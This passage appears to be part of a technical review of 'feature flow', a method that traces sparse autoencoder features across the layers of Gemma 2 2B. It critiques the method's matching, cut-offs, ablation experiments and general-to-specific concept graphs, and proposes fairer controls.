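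### The comparison on layers 14 and 15

Laptev and colleagues tested whether the simpler rule loses anything, using the residual-stream SAEs for layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They applied the layer-skipping test of Balagansky and colleagues, which predicts the next layer's state by moving each activation to its matched feature. Under top-1 matching, the activations of features that share a match add up. They measured explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the true layer 15 state that the prediction reproduces, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

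| Map from layer 14 to layer 15 | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Top-1 cosine between decoder columns | 0.791 |
| Best permutation, folded weights for the prediction | 0.786 |
| Best permutation, unfolded weights for the prediction | 0.751 |

Top-1 matching scored best, but only 0.005 ahead of the best permutation. Using folded weights for the prediction raised the permutation scores by about 0.035, because folding converts each activation from the old feature's typical scale to the new feature's. Using folded weights to find the permutation made almost no difference, except when the matching included encoder biases, where unfolded weights gave a much worse permutation.

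Laptev and colleagues also tried maps that keep the similarity values instead of replacing them with 1, with $k$ from 1 to 5. They built these from decoder columns, from encoder rows, from both together, and from the decoder columns of layer 14 with the encoder rows of layer 15. The last resembles how researchers link transcoder features. A map from folded decoder columns with $k = 2$ beat the permutations, but none of the maps beat plain top-1 matching.

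Explained variance is a crude measure of matching quality. Permutations from encoder rows alone scored 0.747 with unfolded weights, almost as high as the 0.751 from decoder columns. But when Balagansky and colleagues measured how often matched features were active together in layers 19 and 20, they had found encoder-only matching clearly worse. The scores may be close because a few strong features that every method pairs correctly account for most of the variance. The test also covers only one pair of layers and runs forward, from layer 14 to layer 15, while a flow graph relies mainly on backward matches.

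### Matching backward and chaining the links

Laptev and colleagues match features backward to find where each one came from. Forward matching shows where a feature goes, but they consider it less useful for finding new or transformed features.

The example with four features shows why the method matches backward. Let $p$ and $q$ belong to the earlier layer and $a$ and $b$ to the later one. In forward matching, $p$ and $q$ both link to $a$, the closest later feature for each. Nothing links to $b$, so $b$ never enters the graph. If an MLP block had just created $b$, forward matching between residual streams would miss it, even though the method is meant to find such features. Matching backward gives every feature of the later layer, including $b$, a set of scores.

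The method matches features only between neighboring layers and chains these links to cover longer distances. Laptev and colleagues expect direct matching between distant layers to be difficult, because the meaning of features changes substantially as the model processes a text. If $T^{(L \to L-1)}$ and $T^{(L-1 \to L-2)}$ are two transition matrices, their product links layer $L$ to layer $L-2$. A wrong link at one step changes all the matches that the chain traces to earlier layers.

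The resulting graph is a chain of residual-stream features, one per layer, with MLP and attention features attached as side branches. The method scores predecessors only for residual features, so it doesn't trace an MLP feature back to whatever activated it. The particle physics graph, which starts from feature 14548 at layer 24, has 26 residual features and nine MLP features.

Backward matching with $k = 1$ gives every residual feature exactly one predecessor in the previous residual stream, so two chains that meet at a feature are identical from there back to the start of the model. The graphs for two different concepts can therefore share all of their early-layer features.

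For steering, Laptev and colleagues also extend graphs forward from the starting feature and score each added residual feature against its own predecessors. Matching forward and matching backward can pair features differently. In the example, the forward match of $q$ is $a$, but the backward match of $a$ is $p$.

### Cut-offs

Top-1 matching always returns a match, however poor, so the graph needs cut-offs. For steering, Laptev and colleagues end the chain wherever $s^{(R)}$ falls below 0.5, which leaves a run of consecutive layers around the starting feature. They also drop module features (those from the MLP or attention output) that score below 0.15. For the particle physics graph, they raise the MLP cut-off to 0.25.

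The cut-offs for module features are lenient. At a cosine of 0.5, 25% of the target's squared length lies along the matched direction, but this falls to about 6% at 0.25 and about 2% at 0.15. Even 0.15 is roughly twice the cosine that the best of 16,384 random directions would typically reach, but a link that weak is little evidence of where a feature came from.

Laptev and colleagues say that the thresholds for "high" and "low" in the four readings are specific to each layer, while the cut-offs of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.25 each apply to a whole graph. The values chosen can change both the length of a chain and the reading of a feature. In the particle physics graph, the layer 17 feature has an $s^{(R)}$ of 0.48. With the steering cut-off of 0.5, the chain back from layer 24 would have ended at layer 17 or higher instead of continuing to layer 0. The layer 7 feature has an $s^{(R)}$ of 0.3 and an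 $s^{(M)}$ of 0.82. Laptev and colleagues classify it as processed, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would be newborn.

### The procedure and its cost

The pseudocode below traces one feature backward. `D_res`, `D_mlp` and `D_att` hold the decoder matrices for each layer, `t_res` and `t_mod` are the two cut-offs, and `best_match` returns the highest dot product and the index of the column that produced it.

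```
scale every decoder column to length 1
r = index of the starting feature at layer L

while L > 0:
    f = column r of D_res[L]
    s_R, prev = best_match(f, D_res[L-1])
    s_M, m    = best_match(f, D_mlp[L])
    s_A, a    = best_match(f, D_att[L])

    if s_M >= t_mod: attach MLP feature m to r
    if s_A >= t_mod: attach attention feature a to r
    if s_R < t_res:  stop

    link r to prev
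    r = prev
    L = L - 1
```

With 16,384 features per dictionary and 2,304 dimensions, one pass through the loop takes about 113 million multiplications. Tracing a feature from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B to the first takes 25 passes, or about 2.8 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Finding the predecessors of every residual feature at layers 1 to 25 takes about 46 trillion multiplications, which a current GPU can also do in seconds. The decoder matrices for all 26 layers and three sites take about 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

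Training the SAEs takes the most compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope dictionary of this size on 4 billion tokens. Feature flow is data-free only in the sense that matching features needs no more text once the SAEs are trained.

### What the method needs

A full graph of Gemma 2 2B requires 78 SAEs, one for each of the three sites in each of the 26 layers. Their decoder columns must also lie in the same space. Equal dimension alone doesn't guarantee this, because two sets of vectors can have the same number of entries but use different coordinates. Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs meet this condition because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the MLP output after the block's final rescaling, which is the vector that the model adds to the residual stream.

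Gemma Scope's attention SAEs describe the output of the attention heads before the model maps it into the residual stream, so their decoder columns can't be compared directly with those of the residual-stream SAEs. Multiplying the columns by the model's attention output matrix and rescaling weights would in principle give directions in the right space. Laptev and colleagues instead trained their own attention SAEs, following the Gemma Scope procedure. They later suspected that these SAEs weren't trained well enough, because attention features appeared as predecessors far less often than in Llama Scope. A low $s^{(A)}$ in their graphs may therefore reflect a poorly trained SAE rather than an attention block that contributed nothing.

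Leaving attention out is possible but leads to misreading some features. A feature that an attention block created would have low $s^{(R)}$ and low $s^{(M)}$, so it would look unexplained. Droste and colleagues limited their 2026 study to residual and MLP features, with top-1 cosine matching as the baseline.

The obstacle remains in Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind again trained the attention SAEs at the point before the output matrix, so building complete flow graphs for Gemma 3 requires converting those SAEs or training others. Laptev and colleagues tested the matching on Llama Scope but built no graphs for it.

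## Do matched features fire together, and does removing one silence the other?

Feature flow chooses predecessors by their decoder columns, but a decoder column doesn't determine when its feature is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the decoder similarity and the activation similarity of two features can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct the state perfectly. The proof covers two SAEs trained at the same point in a model, and there is no reason to expect a tighter link between SAEs at different points. Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on text to check whether a feature's predecessors are active when it is, and whether removing them turns it off.

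### Which predecessors are active

The researchers took 250 samples from each of four datasets and five tokens from each sample, for a total of 5,000 tokens. The datasets were FineWeb (web pages), TinyStories (simple synthetic stories), Python code and AutoMathText (mathematical writing). For each active residual feature, they recorded which of its three predecessors were active on the same token, which sorts the activations into eight groups. For example, only the residual predecessor is active in "From RES", only the residual and MLP predecessors are active in "From RES & MLP", and no predecessor is active in "From nowhere".

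If cosine similarity predicts joint activation, $s^{(R)}$ should differ between groups in which the residual predecessor is active and groups in which it isn't, and the same should hold for $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ with their predecessors. Laptev and colleagues compared every pair of groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values tend to be higher in one group than in the other. They ran the test separately for each layer and dataset, and counted a difference as significant at $p < 0.001$. For every pair in which only one group had a given predecessor active, that predecessor's score differed significantly in at least 94% of the tests.

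The scores also differed in many cases where they shouldn't have. The MLP predecessor is active in both "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT", yet $s^{(M)}$ differed between these groups in 72% of the tests. Across all pairs of groups in which a predecessor had the same activation status, this rate ranged from 56% to 100%. With enough samples, a significance test detects even small differences, so these counts show that the scores are related to joint activation but not how well they predict it. The plots for layers 8 and 18 are more informative because they show a distinct group of features with a high $s^{(M)}$ and a low $s^{(R)}$ that tend to be active with only their MLP predecessor.

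"From nowhere" is the largest group overall. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features activate sporadically, or that the method has matched them wrongly. They plot each group's share by layer on a scale marked up to 60%, but don't print the values. Even at the layer where "From nowhere" is most common, roughly a third or more of the active features have at least one active predecessor. Under 1% of a dictionary is active at a typical token, so at least one of three randomly chosen features would be active less than 3% of the time. Matched predecessors are active far more often than that, but they leave a large share of activations unexplained.

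The same feature can also change groups from one token to the next. Of the features that fall into any other group on some token, between 72% and 82% also fall into "From nowhere" on another. Half of the "From MLP" features also appear in "From RES". A flow graph gives each feature a single label, such as newborn or translated, but the feature's active predecessors vary with the text. Laptev and colleagues conclude that it is necessary to estimate each feature's most probable groups, which would require running the model on text.

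### How the groups change with depth

Laptev and colleagues divide Gemma's 26 layers into three ranges. In layers 0 to 5, "From nowhere" and "From RES" dominate, and the shares fluctuate. The shares are fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, "From RES" grows, while "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then declines. Laptev and colleagues infer that late layers create fewer new features and mostly pass existing ones along. This is consistent with SAE Match, which found better matches in the later layers of the same model. Results for the four datasets differ mainly in the later layers.

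Llama Scope has a similar pattern over its 32 layers, with ranges of 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, but the groups' shares are much more even, and groups with an active attention predecessor are more common. Laptev and colleagues list the model, the SAE architecture, the training procedure and the data as possible reasons for these differences. Attention groups are still somewhat scarce in Llama Scope, which they take as a sign that their own attention SAEs aren't the only reason for the scarcity in Gemma.

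The cosine scores also separate the groups slightly less well in Llama Scope, possibly because a feature's encoder row and decoder column are less alike there. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between the two is about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and is much lower throughout Llama Scope. The less alike they are, the less well a match between decoder columns should predict when features are active.

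### Removing predecessors

Joint activation doesn't establish causation, so the second experiment intervenes in the model. Suppose that a predecessor with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ has activation $z$ on some token. It contributes $z\mathbf{d}$ to the state $\mathbf{h}$ at that point. Rescaling this contribution by a factor $r$ gives

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (r - 1)\,z\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Setting $r = 1$ changes nothing, and $r = 0$ removes the contribution. Values above 1 strengthen it, and negative values reverse it. The rest of the state is unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model then recomputes everything after that point, and the SAE for $R_L$ gives the target's new activation. Steering uses the same kind of change to alter generated text.

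Laptev and colleagues did this at layers 6, 12 and 18. They again used five random tokens per text, and sampled up to 25 active features for each combination of layer and token. They left out activations in the "From nowhere" group, which have no active predecessor to remove. The sample came to 13,106 active features, and they applied four ways of choosing the predecessor to each:

- top-1, the feature with the highest cosine similarity
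- top-5, all five of the most similar features
- random, one of those five picked at random
- permutation, the partner that a one-to-one matching assigns

They scored the results in two ways. The success rate is the number of times the target became inactive, divided by the number of times it had an active predecessor. The activation change is

$$1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}},$$

where $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are the target's activations before and after the removal. It equals 1 when the target is fully off and 0 when nothing has changed. A target that falls from 8 to 6 scores 0.25 but doesn't count as a success.

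Laptev and colleagues give the results only as charts. Judging from the axes, success rates range from roughly 30% to 70% and activation changes from about 0.2 to 1, depending on the method and which predecessors they removed. The random pick did clearly worse than top-1, which they take as evidence that the closest match is informative about causes. They claim no advantage for the permutation. For MLP and attention predecessors, top-1 and top-5 performed about the same. Top-5 differed mainly when the target had a residual predecessor and one from another block, so the closest match probably misses some causes in those cases.

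The four methods weren't tested on quite the same activations, which makes them harder to compare. Each method has its own predecessors, and a target counts only if at least one of them is active. Top-5 needs only one of its five features to be active, so it finds many more active predecessors than the others, especially in the "From RES & MLP" group. It can also remove several features at once, which should make the target more likely to switch off.

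The success rates also leave out the largest group, the features with no active predecessor. If half of all active features had an active predecessor and removal silenced half of those, the method would have found a removable cause for a quarter of activations. These figures are illustrative, but they are within the range of the charts. The results may not carry over to other SAEs, since *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that a feature for the same token can be necessary under one SAE family and locally redundant under another.

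### Features with several active predecessors

When a target feature had several active predecessors, Laptev and colleagues usually had to remove all of them to silence it. They also found that removing a single predecessor lowered the target's activation less when others were active, and they interpret these results as a sign that the predecessors work together like a circuit.

Simple addition would have the same effect, because $R_L$ is a sum and each source adds its own amount to the target's value. Suppose a residual predecessor adds 5 and an MLP predecessor adds 4, nothing else contributes, and the target's threshold is 2. Removing either one leaves the target active, at 4 or 5, and removing both silences it, even though the two predecessors don't interact. If the residual predecessor had been the only source, removing it would have been enough. The ablations of Balcells and colleagues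 had the same limitation.

One result does point to interaction. In the "From RES & MLP" and "From RES & ATT" groups, removing the residual predecessor switched off the MLP or attention predecessor about as often as it switched off the target. The MLP or attention block's output must therefore have changed, so the block was reading something from the part of the stream that Laptev and colleagues removed.

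Removing every matched predecessor often failed to silence the target feature, which in many cases was about as likely to stay active as to go silent. Laptev and colleagues conclude that the method misses other causes, such as information that attention brings in from other tokens. They also found a few cases in which removing an MLP predecessor seemed to activate an attention predecessor at the same layer. The attention block runs before the MLP, so this couldn't happen in an exact computation. They treat the effect as sporadic, and it suggests some noise in the measurements.

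The evidence from varying $r$ is also ambiguous. As $r$ fell below 1, the activation change grew nonlinearly. Laptev and colleagues read this as a sign that other pathways still carry the information, but a JumpReLU threshold makes the curve nonlinear even with one pathway, because the activation falls steadily and then drops to zero at the threshold. Reducing both residual and MLP predecessors also raised the model's prediction loss more than reducing residual ones alone. Laptev and colleagues take this to show that the MLP's role is critical, though changing two features usually disturbs the state more than changing one.

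### How much of the effect is direct overlap

A residual predecessor can affect the target in two ways. The attention and MLP blocks of layer $L$ may read it and change their outputs, or it may pass along the residual stream into $R_L$, where the target's encoder reads it. The removal experiment measures only the combined effect of these two routes. Ablation research makes the same distinction for effects on a model's output; *Successor Heads* (2023), for example, separates a component's direct effect from its indirect effect through later components, and calls the combination the total effect.

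Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the target's encoder row and $b$ its bias, so that its value before the threshold is $a = \mathbf{e} \cdot R_L + b$. Removing a residual predecessor subtracts $z\mathbf{d}$ from $R_{L-1}$, and the outputs of the two blocks may then change by $\Delta A_L$ and $\Delta M_L$. The target's value changes by

$$a' - a = -z\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d}) + \mathbf{e} \cdot (\Delta A_L + \Delta M_L).$$

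The first term doesn't depend on what the layer computes. It tends to be large when $\mathbf{d}$ has a high cosine similarity with the target's decoder direction $\mathbf{f}$, because $\mathbf{e}$ usually points in a similar direction to $\mathbf{f}$. Feature flow picks the predecessor with the highest such similarity, so it tends to pick features whose removal will lower the target's activation whatever the layer computes.

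For example, let

$$\mathbf{f} = (1, 0, 0), \qquad \mathbf{e} = (0.8, 0.6, 0), \qquad \mathbf{d} = (0.8, 0, 0.6).$$

The predecessor's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target's decoder direction, and so does the target's encoder row, which is a realistic value for Gemma Scope. If the predecessor has activation 10 and nothing else is in the stream, then $R_{L-1} = (8, 0, 6)$. Suppose the layer adds $(2, 0, 0)$ regardless of its input. Then $R_L = (10, 0, 6)$, and with a bias of 0 the target's value is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. With a threshold of 2, the target is active.

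Without the predecessor, the layer still adds $(2, 0, 0)$, so $R_L$ is now $(2, 0, 0)$. The target's value is 1.6, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off. The removal counts as a success with an activation change of 1, even though the layer added the same vector both times.

An MLP predecessor affects the target only through this direct route. The MLP output is the last thing a layer adds, so removing $z\mathbf{d}$ from $M_L$ removes exactly $z\mathbf{d}$ from $R_L$, and the target's value falls by $z\,(\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{d})$. Anyone with the activations and SAE weights could calculate this drop without rerunning the model. The same is true of the MLP ablations Droste and colleagues published in 2026. Removing an attention predecessor is slightly different because the MLP in the same layer takes the attention output as input.

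The direct effect is real, and the method predicts it for a translated feature, which is supposed to pass through the layer unchanged. But it can't establish that the layer used the predecessor to compute something, or that the two features stand for the same concept.

### Controls that would separate the two explanations

The comparison with a random pick from the top five doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the second to fifth matches would do worse under either one. They have a lower cosine similarity with the target than the first match, so they will usually have less direct overlap as well.

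A better control would subtract an unmatched vector with the same overlap as the predecessor. In the example, $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, 0, -0.6)$ has the same cosine similarity with $\mathbf{f}$ and the same dot product with $\mathbf{e}$ as the predecessor. Subtracting $10\mathbf{v}$ from the stream instead of $10\mathbf{d}$ leaves $R_L = (2, 0, 12)$. The target's value is again 1.6, and it switches off as before. In a real model, matching the dot product with the encoder row matters more than matching the cosine similarity, because the dot product determines the direct effect. If removing the actual predecessor still silenced the target more often than subtracting such vectors, the difference would have to come from the attention and MLP blocks.

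A random vector built this way could also be a problem, because the model's states may never vary in that direction. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests SAE-based suppression of personal information, raises this concern. Its alternative control uses the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, at the same token positions and with the same magnitude. For feature flow, those features would also need the right overlap with the target. The closest match has the highest cosine by definition, so a substitute will often overlap less, and the control would then have to subtract more of it to have the same direct effect. If its overlap with the encoder row is half as large, the control must subtract twice as much, which disturbs the stream more.

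The removal experiment could also measure layer $L$'s response directly by recording the change in its combined attention and MLP output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes skipping a whole layer and measuring how much this output changes in each later layer. The dot product of the change at layer $L$ with the target's encoder row is the second term in the equation above, so recording it would separate the two effects for each activation without a substitute vector. The controls would still be useful, because this measurement wouldn't show whether the layer responds to the predecessor in particular or would respond to any disturbance of that size.

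Swapping the matches would provide a simpler baseline. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses this control on SAEs trained with different random seeds on an image model, pairing each of 128 sampled features with another feature's match. Here, this would mean removing an active feature that is the predecessor of a different target, to measure how often a target switches off when an arbitrary active feature is removed. Laptev and colleagues report their success rates without such a baseline.

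## Following a concept from general to specific

Laptev and colleagues describe three flow graphs in detail, for particle physics, weddings and London. In the particle physics graph, the labels begin with general scientific terms and end with the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. Balcells and colleagues had already reported that some features in GPT-2 small become more specialized in later layers. These examples suggest that a model might reach a specific concept by narrowing a broad one layer by layer. But the examples are few, and the researchers' method of finding them could produce the same pattern by itself.

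### The particle physics graph

The graph runs backward from feature 14548 at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 0, and one step forward to layer 25. These are some of the Neuronpedia labels, in shortened form:

| Layer | Label of the residual feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | neglect or care in family relationships |
| 1 | metaphorical language, variables and coefficients |
| 2 | numerical data from surveys and observations |
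| 3 | study results and causes |
| 4 | particle physics and interactions |
| 6 | dark matter detection and experimental setups |
| 7 | particle physics measurements |
| 11 | properties of W and Z bosons |
| 14 | quarks and their properties |
| 17 | gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 20 | particle physics and the Standard Model |
| 24 | particle physics and Standard Model parameters |

Laptev and colleagues describe layers 1 to 6 of the path as mainly about experiments and abstract particle physics. The path concerns measurement from layer 7, moves to gauge bosons (the particles that carry forces such as electromagnetism) at layer 17, and then becomes more theoretical.

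An MLP feature joins the path at both of these turning points. At layer 7, an MLP feature for datasets and classification has a score of 0.82, while the dark matter feature from layer 6 scores only 0.30. At layer 17, an MLP feature for gauge theories scores 0.79 and the previous residual feature 0.48. If the two source directions are perpendicular, their squared cosines add up to the share of the target's squared length that they account for together:

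$$\text{layer 7: } 0.82^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76$$

$$\text{layer 17: } 0.79^2 + 0.48^2 = 0.62 + 0.23 = 0.85$$

Laptev and colleagues don't report the angle between the sources. If the sources have a cosine similarity of $c$ with each other, and scores of $a$ and $b$ with the target, the share is

$$\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2abc}{1 - c^2}.$$

With $c = 0.3$, the share at layer 7 falls from 76% to 68%, and with $c = -0.2$ it rises to 90%. The share can't fall below the 67% that the MLP direction covers on its own.

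At layer 7, the residual link covers only 9% of the target's squared length, so the labels from layers 0 to 6 are weak evidence about the history of the layer 24 feature. The links between layers 7 and 16 are much stronger, with high residual scores throughout. Even there, the path may leave out real causes, since Droste and colleagues found many strong causal links with low decoder cosine similarity.

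### How one direction can refine another

Let $\mathbf{g}$ be a direction of length 1 for a general concept, such as animals, and let $\mathbf{r}$ be a perpendicular vector of length $t$ that distinguishes birds from other animals. The direction for birds is then the sum of the two:

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{r}, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{g}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + t^2}}.$$

A refinement half as long as the general direction gives a cosine of 0.89. One of equal length gives 0.71, and one twice as long gives 0.45.

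Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute this picture to Park and colleagues, who derived it from what concept directions should do. Steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without making "animal" less likely, so the difference between the bird and fish vectors must be perpendicular to the animal direction.

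Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured such angles in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, a study of 44 vision and language models. They represented each concept by the average of its members and took pairs of general and specific concepts from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a dog is a kind of mammal. The average cosine between a specific concept and its parent was about 0.72, which corresponds to a refinement almost as long as the parent vector ($t = 0.96$). The difference between the two was roughly perpendicular to the parent. Averaging could explain part of this. If a parent's vector is close to the mean of its children's vectors, the differences cancel out across the children, so on average they can't point toward or away from the parent.

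In a flow graph, this geometry would produce a recognizable step between the general concept and the specific one. If the previous layer's dictionary contains a copy of the specific feature, the search will return that copy, with a cosine near 1. Otherwise, it will tend to return the general concept rather than a sibling. Shang and colleagues found that the refinements of two siblings point partly away from each other, with an average cosine of −0.30. If the refinements are equally long, two siblings such as birds and fish have a cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.72 between either one and animals.

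Cosine similarity is symmetric, however, so a link of 0.72 could just as well lead from a specific feature at the earlier layer to a general one at the later layer. The lengths of the decoder columns don't help, because the SAEs set them all to one. Only the features' labels or activations can show which is more general.

Refinements also accumulate along a chain. If each one is perpendicular to everything before it, the cosines multiply, so two steps with a cosine of 0.72 each give a cosine of 0.52 between the first and last features, and four steps give 0.27. In the particle physics graph, the weak links at layers 7 and 17 would reduce the cosine between the layer 6 and layer 17 features to $0.30 \times 0.48 = 0.14$, even if nothing changed in between.

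A general-to-specific geometry can also arise without refinement from layer to layer. Nava and Wyart began with the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text. For idealized trees of concepts, they proved that word vectors built from such statistics separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, along their leading axes, and narrower ones, such as birds and fish, along later axes. They found this pattern in word2vec, which has one vector per word and no layers, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. The directions of two features can therefore fit the general-to-specific picture even if the model never computed one from the other. Shang and colleagues also found their pattern at every layer, so general and specific concepts exist side by side throughout the model.

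### Weddings, London, "evidence" and "special"

The wedding graph is built from feature 4230 at layer 12, labelled "terms related to weddings and marriage ceremonies". Its early features concern official meetings and agreements, and those in the second half of the model concern weddings and marriage. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the two are connected because weddings are official events. The concept narrows loosely, from official occasions in general to one type.

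The London graph doesn't fit the pattern. It starts from feature 14455 at layer 12, labelled "mentions of London and its associated contexts", but its matches in the first half of the model concern fashion, and those at layers 17 and 18 concern conferences. Laptev and colleagues suggest the whole graph might represent fashion and design exhibitions in London. Since London isn't a kind of fashion, the path changes topic or mixes several topics.

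As support, they cite *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), which steered Gemma 2 2B with a vector constructed to raise the London feature's activation in the generated text. At very high strength, the text was entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. This supports the flow graph only indirectly, because the graph traces the feature's own decoder direction, and steering with that direction produced no mentions of London even at high strength. If London and fashion often occur together in the training text, that could explain both the steering result and the early matches, even if the London feature didn't develop from a fashion feature.

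Balcells and colleagues give two clearer examples of narrowing in GPT-2 small. A layer 2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, discussions of the economy and science, while a related layer 4 feature responds to evidence in court. Similarly, a layer 5 feature responds to "special" in several contexts, while a layer 7 feature responds to "Special" in the title of a law-enforcement official.

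Both examples come from networks of links based on necessity, the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier feature is also active. This score favors narrowing. Suppose a broad feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of those same tokens. If the broad feature comes first, necessity is 1, but if the narrow one comes first, necessity is 0.1. Sufficiency has the opposite bias and produced examples of broadening, such as the features for names like MetLife and Half-Life that lead to a single feature for "Life". Jaccard similarity treats both directions alike. Balcells and colleagues illustrate it with a group of features for an important moment, which keeps the same meaning from layer 6 onward.

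They say they have no theory of how specialization happens. They suggest comparing the decoder weights of a general feature with those of a later, specific one, and looking in the model's own weights for the source of the difference. In the geometry above, that difference is the refinement $\mathbf{r}$.

### Why the published graphs could mislead

The particle physics labels don't narrow steadily. The label at layer 4 already contains the phrase "particle physics". The labels narrow to W and Z bosons at layer 11 and quarks at layers 12 and 14, then return to particle physics experiments in general at layer 16. After labels about gauge bosons and the Standard Model, the label at layer 21 is "scientific terminology and concepts related to fundamental physics". Other features that Laptev and colleagues picked for the same theme don't go from general to specific either. One at layer 3 concerns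 gravity, while one at layer 18 concerns theoretical frameworks and conceptual models.

The choice of starting feature can also make a chain seem to narrow. A researcher who traces a very specific late-layer feature backward will usually find less specific ones, because most features are less specific than the one they picked. Suppose every layer has the same mix of features, with an average specificity score of 50, and each backward step keeps 90% of a feature's distance from the average. A feature with a score of 90 is 40 points above the average. Ten layers earlier, its expected distance is $40 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 14$ points, for a score of 64. Read from early to late, the chain seems to narrow from 64 to 90, although every layer has the same average specificity. Tracing forward from a very specific early feature would make the chain seem to broaden.

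Laptev and colleagues also present their examples as some of the interesting graphs they found, so the examples don't show how common such graphs are. A concept that stays the same for 20 layers, or one whose labels change at random, would be less likely to appear in a paper.

The labels are another problem because early features may be hard to describe in one line, as Balagansky and colleagues suggested. An odd label at layer 0 may therefore reflect a poor description as much as a poor match. Label quality also doesn't improve steadily with depth. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested machine-written explanations at five depths of Gemma 2 9B, and all three of its quality scores were highest 30% of the way through the model. Its scores for how well an explanation predicts a feature's effect on the output were lowest at 90%.

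Small differences in wording between feature descriptions, such as "particle physics measurements" and "particle physics concepts", may mean very little. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined five coffee-related features from layer 18 of a single SAE, using ten words chosen to fit each feature's description, and found that the descriptions were a poor guide to telling the features apart.

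The labels for one pair of features in GPT-2 small suggest a narrowing that the activations contradict. The earlier feature is labelled as places, particularly beaches, and the later one as Palm Beach. But the later feature is active on 85% of the tokens where the earlier one is (a sufficiency of 0.85). That figure should be far lower if the earlier feature responded to beaches in general and the later one only to Palm Beach, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

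### Specificity across whole dictionaries

Studies that count or measure many features at once avoid the problem of hand-picked examples. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, did this without labels for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Their measure, feature nonlocality, captures how much of the text a feature depends on. For each token $t$ up to the current one, they calculate how strongly a small change in its embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$ would affect the feature's activation $z$. They convert these influences into shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, then take the entropy $H$ of the shares:

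$$p_t = \frac{\|\partial z / \partial \mathbf{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_s \|\partial z / \partial \mathbf{x}_s\|^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

Nonlocality is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence, and 5 bits if 32 tokens share it equally. At layer 12, a feature for the name "Robert" scores near the bottom of the scale, while one for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.0. Average nonlocality rises with depth and levels off around layers 13 to 16. Features in early layers therefore tend to depend on a word or two, and those in later layers on more context.

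This doesn't show whether topics become narrower, because "specific" can mean several things. For example, a feature for "Robert" is specific to one word and needs no context, while a feature for gauge bosons has a narrow topic but may depend on a whole paragraph.

Lin and colleagues also examined the ten nearest neighbors, by decoder cosine similarity, of each of six features at layer 12. These neighbors had similar nonlocality, though their labels often had no obvious connection. Neighbors chosen by label similarity shared a topic but varied widely in nonlocality. If the same is true between layers, a flow graph could link features that use similar amounts of context but concern different topics.

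Evidence from other measurements is mixed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted features that respond to nouns in Gemma 3 4B. The number that respond to particular nouns rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24, while the number tied to a whole category of nouns stayed nearly constant until the last layer. This supports the idea that specific features appear late, but the paper attributes the rise to the model beginning to choose its next word, and some of the counted features may have been active by chance.

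*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) found nearly the reverse in Llama 3.2 3B. Information about individual objects, such as an apple, was easiest to read from the residual stream at layers 2 to 7, then became harder to read, then somewhat easier again in the final layers. The paper suggests that the layers become steadily more abstract. In the image model DINOv2, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that later layers had more features covering an entire WordNet group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, with 90 such features at layer 36 of 40.

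None of these studies followed individual features from layer to layer. A dictionary could contain a greater number of broad features at later layers even if many individual chains of features became more specific, or the reverse.

### A fairer test

A fair test would start from random features at many layers and trace them forward and backward, with a cosine cut-off fixed in advance. If concepts narrow with depth, the later features should be more specific whichever way the researchers trace the chain. If backward chains narrow toward the later layers but forward chains broaden, the pattern probably comes from where the chains start. The SAEs should also have similar sparsity, because differences in sparsity could make one layer's features look broader than the next layer's.

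Raters should not know which layer a feature comes from. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a rating procedure for 1,000 sampled features that could serve as a model. The rater sees ten typical strong activations of a feature, but not the type of SAE, the feature's number or the activation values. The rater decides whether the examples share a coherent concept, only a surface pattern such as an exact word, or no reusable rule. To test narrowing, raters could instead see examples from two linked features in random order and judge which feature covers the broader range.

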